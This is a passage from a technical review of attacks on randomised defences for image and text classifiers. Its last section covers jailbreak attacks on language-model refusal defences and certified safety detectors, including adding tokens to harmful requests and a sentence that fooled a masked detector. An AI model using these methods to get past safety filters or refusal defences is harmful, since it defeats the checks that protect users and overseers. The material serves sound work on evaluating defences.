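Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine image defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. All nine had resisted white-box attackers in experiments, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking in which the defence's design deprives the attacker of a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each design and defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Under attack, those six defences on their own kept at most 9% accuracy, compared with 47% for adversarial training, which does not hide gradients.

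Randomness was one of the three ways these defences obscured the gradient. An attacker who computes the gradient for a single random alteration gets a direction that may be wrong for the next one. The attacker in these tests knew the network, the defence and the probabilities of its random choices, but not the choices it would make for a particular query. The same assumption suits RanMASK, because an attacker may well know the masking rate but cannot know which words will be masked in the next 100 copies.

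Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that an attack has failed only because the defence obscures gradients. The signs are that an attacker with less information does better than one with more, that a single large step beats many small ones, that random guessing finds adversarial images the attack missed, that larger changes do not raise the success rate, and that even unlimited changes do not raise it to 100%. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the list does not cover every case, and that the robustness of random defences often comes from obscured gradients.

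One of these signs also appears in text. Wang and colleagues tested an SST-2 classifier that randomly alters each text once before labelling it. In one experiment, the attacker built adversarial texts against plain BERT, and the defender altered only the finished texts. In the other, the attacker queried the defended system at every step. The table shows accuracy under attack. Without a defence, accuracy was 36.2% under TextFooler and 11.8% under BERT-Attack.

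| Alteration | TextFooler, finished texts | TextFooler, direct attack | BERT-Attack, finished texts | BERT-Attack, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | 59.6% | 74.5% | 35.2% | 68.5% |
| Inserted adverbs | 54.9% | 71.0% | 43.7% | 61.0% |
| One element replaced by a language model | 57.2% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 59.5% |
| Translation into another language and back | 76.6% | 36.0% | 54.1% | 8.5% |

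Translation looks like the best defence on finished texts, but it gives no protection against a direct attack. Wang and colleagues point out that the translation program is itself a neural network, which the attack can exploit. The program also probably returns much the same translation each time, adding little noise to disrupt the search.

The other three rows are more suspicious, because the attacker who queries the defence has more information and still does much worse. The simpler attack finds texts that survive a round of random synonyms, so the randomness must be causing the direct attack to miss them. An attacker who knew about the defence and had a copy of BERT could use whichever approach worked better. The lower figure in each pair is therefore the better estimate of what the defence achieves. For random synonyms under BERT-Attack, that is 35.2% instead of 68.5%.

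### Expectation over transformation

The standard way to attack a randomised image defence is expectation over transformation, which Athalye had introduced with others in 2017. Let t be a random alteration drawn from the defence's distribution T, and let f(t(x)) be the classifier's score on the altered input. A single query shows the attacker this score for one t. The attacker optimises the average over all of them instead:

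E[ f(t(x)) ], with t drawn from T

This works well on images because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ f(t(x)) ]

At each step, the attacker draws some alterations, computes the gradient for each, averages the gradients and moves the pixels slightly in that direction. The average is still noisy, but each step uses fresh alterations, so much of the error cancels over hundreds of steps.

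Words can't be changed in small steps, so an attacker can't use this method on text, but the same objective still applies. The attacker averages each candidate text's score over many random copies and keeps the candidate with the best average. The attacker can get these averages by repeating queries or by simulating the defence on a private copy of the classifier.

An attack on text has to estimate each average more precisely than an attack on images. A greedy search never revises a word once it has chosen it, so a bad choice caused by noise stays in the text.

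A system that averages scores over 100 copies already does most of the averaging that an attacker would otherwise have to do, which is another reason score averaging makes the fairer test. TextFooler's results against averaged scores, unlike its results against votes, resemble a test with expectation over transformation. But even with averaged scores the test is not fully adaptive, because TextFooler stops at the first wrong label.

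### Five random copies against random synonyms

Wang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that uses averaging against their complete system, which substitutes random synonyms only in texts that its detector flags. (They do not name the system, but the baseline figures match those of the complete one.) At each step, the attack made five randomly altered versions of its current text, submitted them and used the average score. The table shows accuracy under each attack.

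| Dataset | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextFooler with averaging | BERT-Attack with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 66.2% | 60.5% | 60.1% | 53.1% |
| SST-2 | 72.3% | 65.1% | 65.8% | 59.3% |
| IMDB | 89.2% | 85.4% | 87.3% | 82.6% |
| MNLI | 68.1% | 66.5% | 63.4% | 60.2% |

The effect is small in accuracy points, and Wang and colleagues call it quite limited, but the number of successful attacks grew more in relative terms. Given clean accuracy of 92.4% on SST-2, TextFooler broke about 20% of the texts without averaging and 27% with it, an increase of about a third. On IMDB, the share rose from about 3% to 5%.

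They give three reasons why averaging does less for text than for images. First, a text has only finitely many meaningful rewordings. Second, text attacks search by trial and error instead of following a gradient. Third, averaging restores the gradient that randomness scrambles on images, but on text it can only filter out candidates that random synonyms would undo. There may be few candidates that withstand those synonyms, and the attack has a limited number of queries to find them.

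If an attacker may change four words of a 20-word sentence and has 50 substitutes for each word, there are about 30 billion possible texts, and a greedy search tries roughly a thousand of them. Still, there may be no text among the 30 billion that fools the classifier. SAFER's certificates prove, for most IMDB reviews, that no rewording succeeds as long as the attacker keeps to a known synonym list. Real robustness could therefore explain part of the IMDB result, although the system that Wang and colleagues tested has no certificate.

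The lack of a gradient is a weaker explanation, because averaging also helps image attacks that use no gradients. *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence that adds fresh random noise to every image. The attacker saw only scores, tried random changes and had up to 100,000 queries. Earlier work had suggested that averaging more than ten answers made little difference, but the noise defence was significantly more vulnerable when the attacker averaged 50.

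Random rotation and random cropping held up better than added noise in the same tests. With 50 answers averaged, rotation beat noise by 4.6 points on one network, and cropping beat it by 3.5. Averaging is therefore more effective against some random alterations than others. Finding out whether random synonyms behave more like noise or more like rotation and cropping would require tests with far more than five copies.

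Five copies probably leave most of the noise in place. In the earlier example of an attacker comparing two words, five repeats raise the chance of picking the better one only from 55% to 60%. The scores in Wang and colleagues' system may have been less noisy, but they do not report how much the scores varied.

The average may also have measured the wrong quantity. The attack altered the text before submitting it, and a defended system that flagged the altered version would alter it again. The attacker would then be averaging over texts with up to 44% of their words replaced, although the defence replaces only 25%. Submitting the unaltered text five times would have measured the right quantity.

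The two attacks may also count success differently. An ordinary attack can stop at a single wrong answer that occurred by chance. If the adaptive attack stopped only when the average of five answers was wrong, its successes were less likely to be due to chance, and the drop in accuracy understates its improvement over the ordinary attack.

The biggest omission is an attack that combines averaging with evading the detector, which Wang and colleagues do not report. Averaging over synonyms does not help a text get past the detector. The earlier estimates of accuracy under a TextFooler attack that evades the detector are lower than the accuracies under the averaging attack on all four datasets, by 33 points on IMDB. The randomness may even help such an attacker tell whether a text was flagged, because an unflagged text gets exactly the same score every time and a flagged one does not.

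### Attacking the votes

Majority votes make expectation over transformation harder to apply to images, because a vote count changes in jumps and has no gradient. Attackers used to get around this by attacking the sum of the members' scores, assuming that an image misclassified by the summed scores would also be misclassified by the vote.

Devvrit and colleagues found that this assumption can greatly overstate the benefit of voting. They tested their vote among three differently trained image classifiers. Accuracy was 65.2% under a powerful attack on the summed scores, but 57.3% when the same attack targeted the individual votes. The best single classifier had an accuracy of 54.9%, so the measured gain from voting fell from 10.3 points to 2.4.

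The difference was larger with a weaker attack method, at 77.1% against 59.6%. Devvrit and colleagues also ran a label-only attack, which left 62.6%. The attacker with more information did better here, as one would expect if the remaining robustness is real.

Text defences collect votes from randomised copies of one text instead of from different models, but an attacker could still use the average score as a stand-in for the vote. Someone who can run the base classifier privately could search for a rewording whose average score across such copies gives the wrong label, then submit it to the voting system.

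This should work well against RanMASK at 5% masking, because the vote and the average rarely disagree. It would presumably remove most of the 47-point advantage that voting showed under TextFooler. At 90% masking the copies differ much more, so the average may predict the vote as poorly as it did for Devvrit and colleagues. There seem to be no published tests of either case.

### Picking one model at random

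Averaging can also mislead the attacker. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, studied a defence that keeps several image classifiers and picks one at random to answer each query. Earlier work had reported that this defence was about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained classifier. It used expectation over transformation and computed the average exactly, since there were only two classifiers.

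Suppose an attacker may move an image by a distance of at most 1. Moving it 0.8 to the right fools classifier A, and moving it 0.8 upwards fools classifier B. The average gradient points diagonally. A diagonal move of length 1 goes only 0.71 to the right and 0.71 upwards, so it fools neither classifier, and the defence appears perfectly robust. But a move of 1 to the right fools A every time, which halves the system's accuracy.

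Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that this can happen with linear classifiers. An attack that follows the average gradient targets a blend of the ensemble's members, which may resemble none of them. They then designed an attack that targets the members one at a time and checks after each step how many it has fooled. The table shows accuracy for ensembles of two classifiers on three standard collections of photographs.

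| Dataset | Random choice, attack on the average | Random choice, attack on the members | Single adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 61.1% | 40.7% | 45.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 33.4% | 17.5% | 22.3% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 35.9% | 19.5% | 24.3% |

The apparent gain of 11 to 15 points becomes a loss of about 5. On CIFAR-10, Dbouk and Shanbhag repeated the comparison with five network designs and two ways of measuring the size of a change, and the ensemble did worse than the single classifier in all ten cases. They also tried to strengthen the attack on the average with ten random restarts, but measured accuracy rose from 61.1% to 63.0%. The restarts found inputs with a higher average error that fooled the classifiers less often, so average error was the wrong quantity for the attack to maximise.

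When a text classifier labels one random copy of the input or counts votes across copies, an attacker should try to increase the share of copies that get the wrong label, rather than lower the correct label's average score. These goals can favour different edits. One edit may lower the correct label's score a little on every copy without changing any labels, while another may flip the label on 40% of the copies and leave the rest unchanged. An attacker who follows the average score may prefer the first edit, although the second does more damage. No published attack on a randomised text classifier seems to have compared the two goals.

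The size of the effect on images probably does not carry over to text. Dbouk and Shanbhag studied a few separately trained models with very different weaknesses. With three models trained to differ from one another, accuracy fell from 43.4% to 14.9% when the attack targeted the individual models. Each model was about 87% robust to images made to fool the others, but not at all robust to images made to fool itself. Random copies of one text all go through the same classifier, so their weaknesses overlap far more.

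### When the classifier learns to ignore the randomness

Gao, Shumailov and others argued in 2022 that random defences involve a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to white-box attackers, and Ali and colleagues restate the point. If training makes a classifier fully invariant to the random alteration, so that f(t(x)) = f(x) for every t, the defended system makes the same predictions as the undefended classifier and has the same adversarial inputs. If the classifier is not invariant, the alteration changes some of its predictions on ordinary inputs and clean accuracy falls. Training on altered inputs to recover clean accuracy may therefore remove the protection.

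Ali and colleagues do not think this is conclusive for attackers who can only send queries. Their defence used random rotations and crops, which image classifiers already learn to ignore in training, yet it gained far more accuracy under attack than it lost on clean images.

Training Wang and colleagues' text classifier on texts with inserted adverbs made it easier to attack, which fits the dilemma. Training it on texts with random synonyms did not, which contradicts it. However, these were ordinary score-based attacks, and the argument concerns white-box ones.

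Heavy masking largely avoids the problem, because copies that hide every changed word get the same label as before the attack. Training on masked text makes the votes more one-sided, so the certificate covers more changed words. Inserting adverbs or adding a little noise inside the model leaves the attacker's words in every copy and offers no such guarantee.

Light masking is closer to the adverb example, because at a masking rate of 5% most of the attacker's words stay visible and the masks barely affect the classifier. When its scores were averaged, RanMASK at that rate was barely more robust than undefended BERT, roughly as expected.

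### Language models: a strong attack and a small certificate

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026) examines upper and lower bounds on the robustness of random defences. An attack gives an upper bound, since a better attack could only lower the figure, and a certificate gives a lower bound.

For the upper bound, the researchers took 50 harmful requests from a public collection and let a white-box attacker add 20 tokens to each. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of ten stock phrases. Four of the defences were deterministic: a filter for improbable text and three methods that add protective text to the prompt. The random defences altered the request, mostly by masking or replacing a quarter of its tokens, and had another model repair the text before the language model answered. The table shows the share of requests refused.

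| Model | Deterministic defences | Random masking | Random token replacement | Random character changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0% | 86% | 82% | 62% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0–2% | 88% | 86% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 80% | 82% | 64% |

Against the deterministic defences, an attacker's knowledge of the defence can matter a great deal. When the same attack prepared its additions against the undefended model, models with these defences still refused 70% to 100% of the requests.

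The paper describes the figures for the random defences as loose upper bounds. The attack suits deterministic systems, and it did not converge within 1,000 steps against heavy randomness. Random masking scores higher than random character changes, but the paper presents the extra noise from masking as a likelier explanation than better protection.

As evidence that true robustness is far lower, they report that a safety detector behind random masking rated a harmful request as safe after someone added a short sentence telling the model not to answer. The detector failed, but this is weaker evidence about the refusal rates in the table, because a model that follows that instruction would refuse, and the test would count the refusal as a success for the defence.

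In the same paper, random masking and random token replacement made Vicuna less safe against a longer, natural-looking attack prepared without any knowledge of the defences. Vicuna refused 66% of requests with no defence, 30% with random masking and 16% with random token replacement. This attack was not limited to 20 tokens, so it does not strictly lower the bounds in the table, but it did far more damage than the attack that was informed about the defences.

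For the lower bound, the researchers certified a safety detector, which is a language model with instructions to label each request safe or unsafe. The smoothed detector raises the alarm if the share of altered copies labelled unsafe exceeds a threshold. If p is that share before the attack and each copy masks every token with probability β, then after d changed tokens the share p′ satisfies

p′ ≥ p − (1 − β^d)

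This is the masking certificate with independent masks. The tests used β = 10%. Even if the detector labels every copy of the original text unsafe, the share of copies guaranteed to be labelled unsafe is only 10% after one changed token, 1% after two and 0.1% after three, so a majority vote could not certify even one change.

The researchers therefore set the threshold at 0.0046%, or about one copy in 22,000. They chose it by classifying 100,000 altered copies of each harmless prompt in a set. If none of a prompt's copies triggers the detector, that prompt's true false-alarm rate is below 0.0046% with 99% confidence. With this threshold, a GPT-4o detector had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens under random token replacement and 2.00 under masking. Vicuna, the weakest detector, averaged 1.02 and 1.00.

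These radii depend heavily on the threshold. The next table gives averages over three detectors, based on GPT-4o, Llama-2 and Vicuna.

| Share of copies needed for an alarm | Certified tokens, masking | Certified tokens, random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0046% | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.1% | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The lowest threshold would be hard to apply in a working system. If the true share of alarms were exactly 0.0046%, the system would need about 65,000 copies of a request for a 95% chance of at least one alarm. The certificates used a million copies per request, and the full set of experiments took roughly two weeks on eight Nvidia H800 processors. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same harmless prompts that they used to check for false alarms, so the false-alarm rate on new prompts could be higher.

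A radius of two tokens is reasonable for requests this short. The researchers estimated by hand how many tokens of each request could change before its harmful meaning might disappear, and the average was 2.12. With a much larger radius, the detector would still flag requests that were no longer harmful. This may have happened when GPT-4o repaired the masked copies for a Llama-3 detector. The radius rose to 2.76, probably because GPT-4o sometimes reconstructed a harmful request from the remaining text.

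Longer texts leave more room for improvement. When the researchers repeated each request five times, the hand-made estimate rose to 14.6 tokens, while the certified radius for masking at β = 25% reached 6.84.

The refusal rates of 80% to 88% and the certified radius of two tokens measure different things, and the paper says they are not directly comparable. The refusal rates show how often a chat model refused after the attack added 20 tokens. The certified radius covers replaced tokens, not added ones, and applies to a separate detector with a very low alarm threshold.

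The certificate uses only the share of copies that the detector labels unsafe, so it must hold for the worst detector with that share. The small radius therefore does not show that an attacker could defeat the GPT-4o detector by changing three tokens. The paper proves that no better bound is possible from this share alone, since some conceivable detector with the same share would fail just beyond the certified radius. Certifying a larger radius would require more information about the actual detector, such as how sharply its output can change between similar texts. The high refusal rates are just as inconclusive, because they come from an attack that could not handle the noise.
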